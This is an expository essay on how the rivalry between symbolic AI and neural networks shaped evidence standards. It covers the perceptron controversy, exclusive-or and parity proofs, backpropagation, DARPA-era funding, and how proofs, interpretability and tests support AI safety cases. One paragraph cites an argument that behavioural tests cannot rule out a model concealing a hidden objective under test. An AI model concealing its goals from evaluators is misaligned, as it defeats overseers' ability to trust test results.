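# How the rivalry between symbolic and connectionist AI shaped what counts as evidence of safety

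## Symbolic AI, connectionism and three ways to support a safety claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks that seem to require intelligence in people, such as proving a theorem, translating a letter or recognising a face. Since the 1950s, researchers have followed two main approaches. Symbolic AI uses explicit symbols and rules, written by people, to draw logical inferences. Connectionism trains networks of simple connected units from examples. Its present form is deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots. The two camps competed for money and for the right to define the field. They also disagreed about what should persuade a sceptic that a machine works: a proof, a mechanism that people can read, or a good score on a test. Developers and regulators now face much the same choice when someone claims that an AI system is safe. Whether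 the old rivalry influences how they choose is a historical question.

### The two approaches

Suppose a bank wants a computer to flag risky loans. A symbolic programmer would interview experienced loan officers and write down what they know as rules, such as "if the applicant missed more than two payments in the past year, and debts exceed 40 per cent of income, then mark the loan as risky". When the program flags an application, the bank can list the rules that led to the verdict. Such programs, called expert systems, reached their commercial peak in the 1980s. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a social history of symbolic and connectionist AI, reports that an early one, MYCIN, held 600 rules for diagnosing blood infections. Its designers kept the rules separate from the "inference engine", the general procedure that decides which rule to apply and when, so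 that an expert could revise one rule without rebuilding the program. Rules that are easy to read can still be wrong, because a loan officer's prejudice can be written down as clearly as sound knowledge.

A connectionist would train a network on the bank's records of past loans and how they turned out. The sociologist Olazaran (1991) writes in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that such networks "are not programmed, but 'trained.'" The simplest network is a single unit, which multiplies each fact about the applicant by a number called a weight, adds up the results and flags the loan if the total passes a threshold. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for each missed payment, 3 for debt as a share of income and −0.5 for each year in the present job, and the threshold is 2. An applicant with two missed payments, debts of half a year's income and one year in the job scores 1.6 + 1.5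 − 0.5 = 2.6, so the unit flags the loan. If the records show that this borrower repaid, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the score, then moves on to the next record.

A unit with three weights is easy to interpret. Useful networks, however, have many layers of units, each layer taking the previous one's outputs as inputs, and the largest have many billions of weights. No single weight in such a network represents a reason for flagging a loan. Any reasons are spread across all the weights, and recovering them is itself a research problem.

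### Money and prestige, 1956–2026

John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in 1956, partly to set their programme apart from cybernetics, the earlier study of self-correcting machines from which neural networks came. Networks still had admirers and US Navy money around 1960, chiefly for a learning machine called the perceptron, but from 1964 to 1974 the symbolic groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 per cent of the AI research money from the US Air Force and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Funders lost patience with both camps in the early 1970s. Expert systems brought money and prestige back to the symbolic side in the 1980s, until their market collapsed, and by the early 1990s researchers had almost stopped using the term AI. Networks had revived by then, but from about 1995 to 2007 rival statistical methods had more prestige,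 and advocates of networks struggled to publish and relied mainly on one Canadian research institute. Opinion changed after a network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and Google, Facebook and Baidu supplied data and computing power on a scale that universities could not match. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that by mid-2026 revenues from the most advanced models had grown by over 400 per cent in a year, and that the year's AI investment was on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy.

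Cardon and colleagues also tried to measure this reversal. They gathered 65,522 publications on symbolic topics and 106,278 on connectionist ones from the Web of Science, a citation database, and compared how many publications each group cited from each period between 1935 and 2005. Connectionist work led in the cybernetic years, symbolic work from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work again from the mid-1990s.

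That last date seems inconsistent with the lean years of 1995 to 2007. The likely reason is that the search picked up any indexed paper that used a phrase such as "artificial neural network", including papers by engineers and scientists who applied networks to their own problems and had no say over who got into the leading AI conferences. Citations therefore track use, and only loosely track prestige inside the field. The broad pattern still holds, but the curve cannot show who had the authority to decide what counted as good evidence in a given year.

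### A safety claim and its evidence

"The loan program is safe" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify for whom, in what use, or compared with what. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power answer such questions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat a general claim of acceptable safety as a placeholder for narrower ones, such as that a system is safe when authorised employees use it on text from internal sources. Here, a safety claim is a statement that a given system, used in a given way, will keep a given harm below a stated level.

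Three kinds of evidence can support a safety claim. A proof shows mathematically that the system meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Inspecting the internals means looking for the computations that produce the system's behaviour. A behavioural test means running the system on chosen inputs and scoring the outputs. Few systems are small enough for all three, but *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one that is, a tiny transformer (the type of network inside current language models) whose only task is to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The researchers trained 151 versions from different random starting points.

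Suppose a monitoring device used one of these networks to report the highest of four sensor readings, and a wrong report were the harm. The safety claim might then be that the device will report wrongly less than 10 per cent of the time on readings spread evenly over the range.

The obvious first step is a behavioural test, in which the tester draws 300 sets of readings at random and checks the network's answers. If all 300 are right, the true error rate is very probably below 1 per cent, because a network with a higher error rate would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. That result comfortably supports the claim, and the test takes little effort. However, the inference holds only while the device meets readings like those in the test, and the tester cannot tell from the score if that changes.

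Inspection gives the tester some idea of where a network might fail. Gross and colleagues inspected the network and found that it uses a simple method. Its attention mechanism, which sets how much each input counts, gives every number roughly 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it, so the largest input dominates. A second component then copies the dominant number to the output. The order of the inputs hardly matters, and accuracy did not change when the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on order. They also found that the copying component is unreliable for numbers below about 7. If inputs are sampled evenly, all four are that small in only about 0.01 per cent of cases, so a random test of 300 cases would include none of them about 96 per cent of the time. But a device whose sensors normally read between 0 and 6 would give the network such inputs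 almost all the time.

Proof can settle the claim outright, but it can require a lot of computation. Gross and colleagues ran the networks on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs and found an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. Because this test covers every input, it is itself a proof, but it took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and they could not manage it for inputs longer than four numbers. To shorten the proof, they used what they had learned from inspection. Since the order of the numbers hardly matters, they could check a much smaller set of simplified inputs, with at most three different numbers in each, and assume the worst about how the rest might deviate. This cut the computation about four-million-fold but lowered the average accuracy they could guarantee to 95.3 per cent. A still shorter proof guaranteed only 70.2 per cent.

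The researchers could guarantee less in the third calculation than in the first, even though the networks were no worse. A proof has to assume that every unexplained part of the network does the most damage possible. The 95.3 per cent bound therefore establishes the device's safety claim and the 70.2 per cent bound leaves it open, but both are consistent with the measured score. All of these guarantees also assume, as the random test does, that readings are spread evenly over the range, and a proof that the system meets the specification cannot show that the specification describes the sensors.

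Nobody can list all the possible inputs to a system that answers open-ended questions or writes software, and for such systems the three kinds of evidence diverge. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the forerunner of the 2026 agenda, describes formal verification, or machine-checked proof, as a complete guarantee given its assumptions. It adds that current methods could not yield strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave. Inspection has not provided those assurances either. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), such proofs would need far more understanding than researchers can extract from large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the belief that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

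Tests remain feasible at any size, but they suit some claims better than others. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that tests are enough to show that a model has a given capability or to bound its demographic bias. They argue that tests are not enough to show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals its objective under test produces the same results as a model that never had one. Their argument is sound for claims of absence, but many useful safety claims, including the sensor device's, are about rates.

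### How disputes over evidence end

Suppose the bank's network has flagged loans correctly 98 per cent of the time for three years. One manager concludes that it works. Another points out that the economy was booming and almost everyone repaid. Both have read the figures correctly. Sociologists of science call this interpretative flexibility: people can reasonably interpret the same result in more than one way, and a determined critic can always find another assumption to question. A dispute reaches closure when the scientific community stops treating it as open, for whatever reason. The winning interpretation then shapes textbooks and hiring decisions, and the losing one gets harder to defend each year, even if no new evidence appears against it.

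Scholars disagree about what brings closure about. Olazaran, following the sociologist Harry Collins, holds that evidence alone is never enough, and that the winning side's technical superiority is a result of closure and so cannot be its cause. Many historians and philosophers find this too strong. *We are All Rationalists, but it is not Enough* (Pellegrini, 2023) reviews the same disagreement over continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 and geologists accepted about fifty years later. The usual explanation is that plate tectonics had by then supplied better evidence or solved more problems, while a rival explanation is that geologists' style of thought had changed. One can use the word "closure" without taking a side, and there is good reason to do so in AI, because the dispute over neural networks closed against them in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. A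 closure that is later reversed may have rested on thin evidence, or on evidence that was good at the time but that later machines and methods superseded.

In these terms, the historical claim has three steps. Symbolic and connectionist researchers valued different kinds of evidence. Funders and institutions then decided which kind counted through the work they funded and published. Those decisions still affect how people judge safety claims.

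The first two steps are fairly well documented. For example, Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that the official reading of the perceptron dispute, on which researchers had to abandon networks, owed its standing to the institutional rise of symbolic AI. The third step is the least established, though present practice is consistent with it. Of the 112 safety-case studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, they list about forty as using behavioural evidence, fourteen formal methods and six evidence from a model's internals. But a field with no history of rivalry might show the same proportions, because tests are easy to run and work on any system. Seth and Sankarapu attribute the preference for behavioural evidence to pressure to release products quickly, competition between states and the convenience of measures that are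 easy to compute, without mentioning the old camps. To establish the third step, a historian would have to show that the people who set today's standards took ideas from the earlier settlements that they would not have reached anyway.

### Where the labels mislead

The rivalry between symbolic AI and connectionism is different from the choice between proof and test scores as evidence. Symbolic AI and formal verification share roots in logic, and some of the earliest symbolic programs proved theorems. But a symbolic programmer writes a program that reasons, while a verifier proves that a program of any kind meets its specification. Most expert systems came with no proof, and Gross and colleagues proved their theorems about a neural network. Not all leaders of symbolic AI put proof first, either. In a 1970 passage that Cardon and colleagues quote, Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert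 wrote that in work with rules of thumb, the distinction between true and false matters less than the one between fruitful and sterile.

The connectionist label needs as much care, because statistical learning, the fitting of models to data, covers much more than neural networks. It includes decision trees, Bayesian networks (diagrams of probabilistic dependence) and the support vector machine, a method from 1992 that did very well on small datasets. Some of the sharpest arguments about evidence were between researchers who all used methods that learn from data. Supporters of the support vector machine often objected to neural networks by saying, "It's not convex!" Training a model means searching for the settings with the least error. In a convex problem the errors form a single bowl, so a search that keeps going downhill must reach the bottom. A neural network's errors form a landscape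 with many hollows, and the search may stop in one that isn't the lowest. The objectors thought that without a guarantee, working with neural networks was a knack rather than a science. Yann LeCun, one of the few who had kept working on them, accepted the mathematics but argued that if experiments kept showing that networks worked where theory offered no guarantee, the theory was the wrong one for the job. Researchers within statistical learning therefore disagreed about whether good results were enough without guarantees, which makes the first step of the historical claim less tidy than the names of the two camps suggest.

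## Mathematical argument: the dispute over perceptrons

Researchers were arguing about guarantees and experiments long before the support vector machine. In the 1960s they argued about the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published correct proofs that simple perceptrons cannot perform certain tasks, and many AI researchers concluded that neural networks in general were a dead end. The proofs did not support such a broad conclusion, but most of the field accepted it until the 1980s.

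### How a perceptron computes and learns

Rosenblatt's first machine, the Mark 1, received pictures on a grid of 400 photocells, which he called the retina. According to Olazaran, fixed wires connected the photocells, largely at random, to 512 "association units". Each unit could take up to 40 wires and fired when enough of the right cells were on. Adjustable connections carried the association units' signals to eight output units, which gave the machine's answer. The weight of each adjustable connection was set by a variable resistor with its own motor, and the whole machine filled a room.

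An output unit does the same sum as the loan-scoring unit in the bank example. If its inputs are v₁ to vₙ, each either 0 or 1, its weights are w₁ to wₙ and its threshold is θ, then its output o is

o = 1 if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ, and o = 0 otherwise.

During training, someone shows the machine a picture, compares o with the correct answer t, and changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = η(t − o)vᵢ,

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step. If the answer was right, t − o is zero and nothing changes. If the unit stayed silent when it should have fired, the weights on its active inputs go up by η, and if it fired when it should have stayed silent, they go down by η. Weights on inactive inputs stay put, since they played no part in the mistake.

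Take a unit with two inputs that should fire only when both are on. To keep the arithmetic short, hold the threshold at 1, start both weights at 0.3 and let η be 0.5. With neither input on, or just one, the total is at most 0.3 and the unit correctly stays silent. With both on, the total is 0.6, so it stays silent again, this time wrongly. The rule raises both weights to 0.8. Two active inputs now give 1.6 and the unit fires, while a single one gives 0.8 and it doesn't. The training is over after one correction. (A real perceptron learns its threshold as well, by treating it as a weight on an extra input that is always on.)

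In 1960 Rosenblatt published the perceptron convergence theorem, which made his name. If some setting of a perceptron's adjustable weights classifies every training example correctly, the training procedure will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights, provided that every example keeps being presented. Minsky later said that he hadn't believed this at first, and that he had "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it. The theorem doesn't show whether a working setting exists for a given task, or how the machine will classify pictures outside the training set.

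The US Office of Naval Research (ONR), which paid for the perceptron project, presented it to the press in July 1958 with a simulation on an IBM computer. The simulated perceptron was shown 100 squares, each on the left or the right of a field, and identified the correct side 97 times. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". But a simple perceptron grouped pictures by how far they overlapped on the retina, so it could not recognise that a square on the left and a square on the right were the same shape. Rosenblatt acknowledged this in print the same year, and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen unsolved problems with his machines.

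### Exclusive-or

The smallest task that defeats a single unit is exclusive-or, in which the unit must fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Any weights that did the job would have to satisfy four conditions, one for each pair of inputs:

- Inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 < θ.
- Inputs (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ ≥ θ.
- Inputs (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ ≥ θ.
- Inputs (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

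Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. The first condition makes θ positive, so 2θ is greater than θ and w₁ + w₂ must be too, which contradicts the fourth. No weights and threshold can satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any. Geometrically, the four input pairs are the corners of a square, and a single unit can only divide them with one straight line. The corners that should give 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two.

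One extra unit removes the difficulty. This "hidden" unit sits between the inputs and the output, and has a threshold of 1.5 so that it fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 1 on each input and a weight of −2 on the hidden unit. It therefore fires when one input is on, because its total is 1, but not when both are on, because its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

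The limits of single-layer networks were already known in 1969. In a 1961 review of learning machines, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate them and pointed out that networks with several layers can compute any logical function. But nobody had a reliable way to train multilayer networks. The perceptron rule requires a correct answer t for every unit whose weights it adjusts, and the training examples provide one for the output unit but not for hidden units.

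### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the same New York high school, and by the late 1950s they were arguing at conferences before appreciative audiences. Minsky had worked on neural networks himself before turning to symbolic AI. When Papert, a South African mathematician, came to MIT in 1963, he and Minsky set out to establish exactly what perceptrons could not do. Papert (1988) recalled in *One AI or Many?* that it could take years to prove a single intuition or find it flawed. They published their book, *Perceptrons*, in 1969.

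They had to restrict the association units to prove anything interesting, because a unit that received every cell of the retina and could compute any function would solve the whole problem alone. Their perceptrons therefore had one layer of adjustable weights, no loops, and association units that each received only part of the picture. In one version, they limited how many cells each association unit could receive, and called the largest number received by any unit the perceptron's order. In another, they confined each unit to cells inside a circle of fixed diameter. Both limits reflect the appeal of a parallel machine, which is that many simple local computations might add up to a global one.

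Parity is the task of deciding whether the number of active cells is odd or even. With two cells it is exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit receives input from every cell of the retina. Parity depends only on m, the number of active cells out of n. If a perceptron computes parity, averaging its total over every possible rearrangement of the cells still gives the right answers, because rearranging cells doesn't change m. The averaged total depends only on m, and if no association unit receives input from more than k cells, it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It has to be below the threshold when m is 0, at or above it when m is 1, below it again when m is 2, and so on up to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross the threshold at most k times, and this one has to cross it n times, so k must be at least n. For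 the Mark 1's retina, that means a unit with 400 wires, ten times as many as any of its units could take.

The other famous theorem concerns connectedness, the task of deciding whether the active cells form a single figure. The proof uses drawings of three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short upright joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If the two uprights join the middle bar to different neighbours, all three bars form one figure. If they join it to the same neighbour, the remaining bar is disconnected. The bars are so long that no association unit receives input from both ends, so the output unit's total is the sum of a contribution from the left end, one from the right end and one from the unchanging middle. The two connected drawings contain each version of each end exactly once between them, and so do the two disconnected drawings, so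 the two pairs must have equal combined totals. But to classify the drawings correctly, each connected one must reach the threshold θ and each disconnected one must fall below it, so the connected pair must total at least 2θ and the disconnected pair less than 2θ. A perceptron with such association units therefore cannot decide connectedness, by the same contradiction as in exclusive-or, with the two ends of the drawing in place of the two inputs.

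Minsky and Papert proved that the order a perceptron needs to recognize connectedness grows without bound as the retina grows. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, some association units would need to receive input from many hundreds of cells. An ordinary computer program, by contrast, does the task with very little memory. It finds an active cell, marks all the active cells reachable from it step by step, erases them, and checks whether any are left.

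David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are no better at these tasks. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and readers could hardly tell which of the two spiral patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* was connected without tracing them. His reply is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but a weaker defence of it as the working machine that his side had also promised.

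The book contained no theorem about networks with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert wrote that they saw no reason to expect the virtues of the simple perceptron to carry over to such networks, and offered "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem.

The negative results depended mostly on the restriction to one layer. Exclusive-or circuits like the one above can be stacked. The first set of circuits computes exclusive-or for pairs of the 400 cells in the Mark 1's retina, the next set does the same for pairs of those results, and so on until one answer is left, which is the parity of the whole picture. The stack needs 399 circuits, or 798 threshold units. It has no loops, and no unit receives more than three inputs. With enough layers, then, local judgements can be combined into a global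 one. This shows only what a layered network can compute. Minsky and Papert had relied on intuition to answer whether training would ever find the weights.

### Why the networks groups stopped

Olazaran interviewed many of the surviving participants in the United States in 1989, wrote to others, and read the projects' reports. On this evidence, the researchers closest to the work did not regard the theorems as fatal. Bernard Widrow of Stanford University, who led one of the three main American projects, thought the book was good mathematics about a machine that its writers had defined too narrowly. His group was already working with more complicated networks, so he considered the proofs "pretty much irrelevant". Widrow was right about the proofs' scope, but his group had no results with those networks that could have persuaded an outsider.

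Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had invented a learning rule in 1960 for a unit they called the adaline. Rosenblatt's rule changes the weights by a fixed step after a mistake, whereas theirs changes them in proportion to the gap between the correct answer and the unit's total before the threshold is applied. They combined adalines into larger machines, the biggest with 1,000 adjustable weights, and repeatedly tried to train two layers at once. "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", Widrow told Olazaran. Around 1965 the group turned to radio antennas that learn to ignore a jamming signal. Such an antenna needs only one unit, with no threshold, and Widrow could prove that it worked. Engineers outside AI later used the same rule successfully to cancel echoes on telephone lines and in modems.

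At Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen's group took up perceptrons after a visit from Rosenblatt. With US Army money, it built Minos, which had 6,600 adjustable weights, the most of any network machine of the time. Its published results were limited. In one early test, the group trained Minos on 75 images of military map symbols. After 75 passes through these images, it was still getting about five wrong per pass. The test ended when the slide projector broke. The money ran out in 1966. By then the group had hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught its members LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. They spent the next several years building Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its actions with symbols, and became one of the leading symbolic AI groups.

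Only Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons. His last project, Tobermory, was meant to see, hear and speak, and its parts filled a large room at Cornell University. He could not interest other groups in it, and he died in a sailing accident in 1971. Block's review remained his side's main reply to *Perceptrons*.

### Money and the causes of the decline

Olazaran's funding figures are recollections, and they don't agree. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official throughout the period, remembered that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, which backed the symbolic groups, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. But Richard O'Brien, who ran Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had until recently received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" in grants. Both may be right, since Denicoff was talking about a single agency, and Rosenblatt also had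 projects on memory in rats and on detecting planets. Both men agreed that the money later fell short of what Rosenblatt wanted. O'Brien blamed the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget, which required military research to have a direct military use. But Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums well before *Perceptrons* appeared.

The two camps shared a funder from the start. According to an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the Navy funded Rosenblatt's laboratory, and Minsky's early work at MIT drew on money from the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research, which also paid for the Mark 1. Minsky and Papert both later acknowledged that competition for funds was one of their reasons for writing *Perceptrons*.

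Many accounts blame the book for the decline in neural network research that followed. The university course text *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* attributes the near-complete abandonment of neural networks for more than a decade to how AI researchers interpreted the book's theorems. Minsky encouraged this view while it flattered him, telling the journalist Jeremy Bernstein in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

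The dates are evidence against the claim that *Perceptrons* ended neural-network research, because Widrow's group and SRI's had both given up by about 1966, three years before the book was published. Minsky was already influential by then, however. He had criticised perceptrons in a widely read paper of 1961 and had advised SRI as a consultant, and Rosen remembered him as having "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Rosen and Widrow could therefore have blamed him when Olazaran asked them why they had stopped, but they talked mainly about their failure to train more than one layer and, in SRI's case, about money. Their answers are the best evidence available on why they stopped, because people seldom volunteer their own failure when they could blame a rival.

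It also counts against Olazaran's view that technical superiority cannot close a scientific controversy. He argues convincingly that nothing in the theorems required anyone to give up on layered networks. But researchers could see that the symbolic programs of 1965 ran and the layered networks didn't learn before anyone had declared a winner.

Limited hardware is also often blamed for holding back neural networks. SRI had no digital computer for simulations until 1964, and a perceptron with thousands of motors was impractical. Papert dismissed this explanation, writing that the celebrated network demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and could have been done "in 1970 with ease". He had a motive for playing down technical progress, but his point is hard to dispute for the small examples he was discussing, which were held back by the lack of a training method. Large networks, however,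 did have to wait for faster machines.

The book's effect is easier to see in the 1970s, when it may have discouraged people from looking for the method. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered Minsky and Papert's "political hostility" to his results. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, argued in 1976 that the absence of any specific competing hypothesis was evidence for the symbolic approach, but the theorems had by then helped to create that absence. Outside American AI, work on networks continued. Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and others in Europe developed them as models of the brain, and a British government review of AI in 1973 gave such work as much attention as it gave symbolic AI.

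### Backpropagation and the revival

The method that eventually trained layered networks, backpropagation, generalises Widrow and Hoff's rule of 1960. A hard threshold is awkward for learning because a slight change in a weight usually changes nothing, and then at some point flips the output completely. Backpropagation replaces the threshold with a smooth curve f that rises gradually from 0 to 1. A small change in any weight, however deep in the network, then produces a small change in the final error, and calculus gives its size. For an output unit with total s and output o, the error signal is

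δ = (t − o) f′(s),

where f′(s) is the slope of the curve at s. A hidden unit has no correct answer of its own, so it gets a share of the output's error signal, in proportion to the weight w that connects the two:

δ_hidden = f′(s_hidden) · w · δ.

If the hidden unit feeds several others, their contributions are added. Every weight in the network then changes by the product of η, the error signal of the unit it leads into, and the input it carries. Widrow, SRI and Rosenblatt had been unable to solve this step.

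David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams set out the method in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes that Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group published in 1986. In one demonstration, Papert reports, a network learned exclusive-or after 2,232 presentations, each of a single pair of inputs with the correct answer. He thought a believer would note that a network had learned a task one layer cannot do, while a sceptic would note that it had needed more than two thousand attempts at a problem with four cases. He and Minsky warned that the new theories might rest "on quicksand", because the examples were toy problems and nobody had shown that the method would work on problems of realistic size.

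Networks with many billions of weights are now trained with descendants of backpropagation, so the practical half of the warning has turned out wrong. The theoretical half has held up better. In 1969 Minsky and Papert had asked for a convergence theorem for layered networks, comparable to Rosenblatt's for one layer. Backpropagation came with no such theorem, because training a layered network is not a convex problem. Network researchers reopened the dispute with working examples, and most of the field accepted these as an answer to a mathematical objection.

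In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in 2011, Minsky dismissed as a "false rumor" the belief that a different way of training had overcome the limits he and Papert had found. He maintained that a machine that passes signals from layer to layer without loops cannot learn to count the objects in a picture. As a claim about what such networks can compute, this is wrong for pictures of a fixed size, because enough layers can compute any function of the picture's cells. But a fixed network without loops cannot handle pictures of every size, and the 1969 theorems about one layer still hold. The belief Minsky dismissed was false only if it meant that someone had refuted those theorems.

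### How the history was rewritten

According to the official history, Minsky and Papert had proved neural networks hopeless. When the field revived, this account was replaced by one in which the networks had been promising from the start and an unfair book had held them back. In the 1996 article, Olazaran takes this rewriting as further evidence that the theorems had always been open to more than one reading.

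Papert parodied this version in 1988 as the tale of Snow White. Artificial intelligence is jealous of her natural sister and wants the favour of "Lord DARPA" (ARPA under its later name). She sends Minsky and Papert as huntsmen to kill her sister, but the heart they bring back is a pig's. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* retold the fable and reported that Papert conceded that the networks had won the contest for favour. Papert himself admitted to some hostility and to a wish to stop money going to misleading applications. But he objected that more than half of *Perceptrons* was about what perceptrons can do, and he blamed AI researchers' desire for universal mechanisms for turning a study of one machine into a verdict on all of them.

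That differs from the story Minsky told in 1981, in which he and Papert had, in Bernstein's words, "set out to kill the perceptron". Minsky changed his account too, and reportedly told a neural networks conference in 1988 that he regretted the book's chilling effect. Each version suited its teller at the time. In the old history, symbolic researchers had won on the merits, while in the new one, network researchers had been the victims of a rival. Both largely omit the mid-1960s, when the network groups stopped because they were stuck.

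### The reach of a theorem

The proofs were correct, so checking them more carefully would not have prevented the mistake. Readers made it afterwards, when they repeated the conclusion without its conditions (one adjustable layer, no loops, and association units that were each connected to only part of the input). A proof that a system is safe can be misread in the same way, and that error is more dangerous because it leads people to trust a system rather than neglect one.

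In the bank's loan unit, the weight for missed payments is 0.8. Because this weight is positive, one more missed payment always raises the score, so it can never turn a flagged application into an unflagged one. A regulator might well ask for this property. If the bank adds hidden units to improve accuracy and keeps every direct weight the same, the new network may still have the property, but the positive weight no longer proves it. In the exclusive-or network, for example, both direct weights are positive, yet switching on the second input when the first is already on turns the output off, because the hidden unit subtracts more than the second input adds.

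## Scored competitions: how funders replaced expert judgement

Both sides in the perceptron dispute could interpret the same results in their own favour, and most arguments in AI went much the same way for three decades. In the mid-1980s DARPA (formerly ARPA), which funded much of the field, stopped trying to follow the arguments and instead set a task, held back the test data and compared scores. A shared task, dataset and scoring rule together are called a benchmark, and benchmark scores have since become the usual evidence that an AI method works.

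In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) give a detailed history of the change. They interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced the tests, and read archives such as the papers of Edward Feigenbaum, the pioneer of expert systems. They also counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. The counts begin six years after DARPA's first speech tests, so Koch and Peterson have to rely on documents and participants' memories to show what the tests changed.

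### Funding people instead of projects

J. C. R. Licklider, who directed ARPA's computing work from 1962 to 1964, had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" In 1963 he gave MIT $2.2 million, much of which went to Minsky. The agency then gave MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon two or three million dollars a year, with few conditions. It later began to require a military justification, but Feigenbaum recalled that what he and his colleagues knew about the military "could be put in a thimble". DARPA's staff found the researchers' justifications so poor that they wrote their own, which the researchers never saw.

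Because nobody can tell in advance which basic research will pay off, there is a respectable case for funding able people and letting their peers judge the results. But the peers have to agree roughly on what a good result looks like, and in AI they didn't. John McCarthy thought intelligence was logical reasoning, while Minsky thought it emerged from many small specialised modules. Minsky said of McCarthy's programme, "If he wins it will be nice, but he can't."

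Researchers usually showed progress on toy problems, small self-contained tasks such as stacking simulated blocks or playing out simplified chess positions. They hoped the same methods would work on bigger tasks, but they seldom did. If a program has ten options at every step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. A computer that checks all the five-step plans in one second needs more than a day to check the ten-step plans. This growth is called combinatorial explosion. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the name "the fallacy of the first step" for the belief that success on a toy problem is a step towards general intelligence.

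DARPA's programme managers were in no position to correct the mistake. Koch and Peterson quote a DARPA-commissioned history of the agency's large computing programme of the 1980s, according to which managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and grantees kept a "code of silence" so as not to embarrass one another in front of them. At review meetings, managers therefore went by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness", and by whether the other grantees seemed gripped or lost. They were inferring the experts' judgement from their reactions, and the experts were all funded from the same budget. Some of the experts also helped to plan that budget. Feigenbaum remembered "terrific" meetings at which 20 or 30 leading researchers helped ARPA to choose its next projects. He also said that outsiders saw an "in" group of a few founders and their students.

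### Lost credibility

The first serious challenge came when Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no stake in AI, to review the field. His 1973 report concluded that results had fallen far short of the promises, and blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion. British support for AI then shrank to a few universities. McCarthy and others disputed the report in a televised debate, but both sides were offering expert opinion, and nobody had a measurement that could settle the disagreement.

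In the United States the sharpest critic was John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory. In 1966 he wrote a discouraging report on machine translation for the National Academy of Sciences. Three years later, in a letter to an acoustics journal, he compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". He wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour", and he wanted research that yielded "simple, clear, sure knowledge". American funders supported little speech and language research until the mid-1980s, apart from one more attempt between 1972 and 1975.

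Pierce was right about the evidence but too pessimistic about the technology. IBM kept working on speech recognition with its own money, and by 1984 it could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence.

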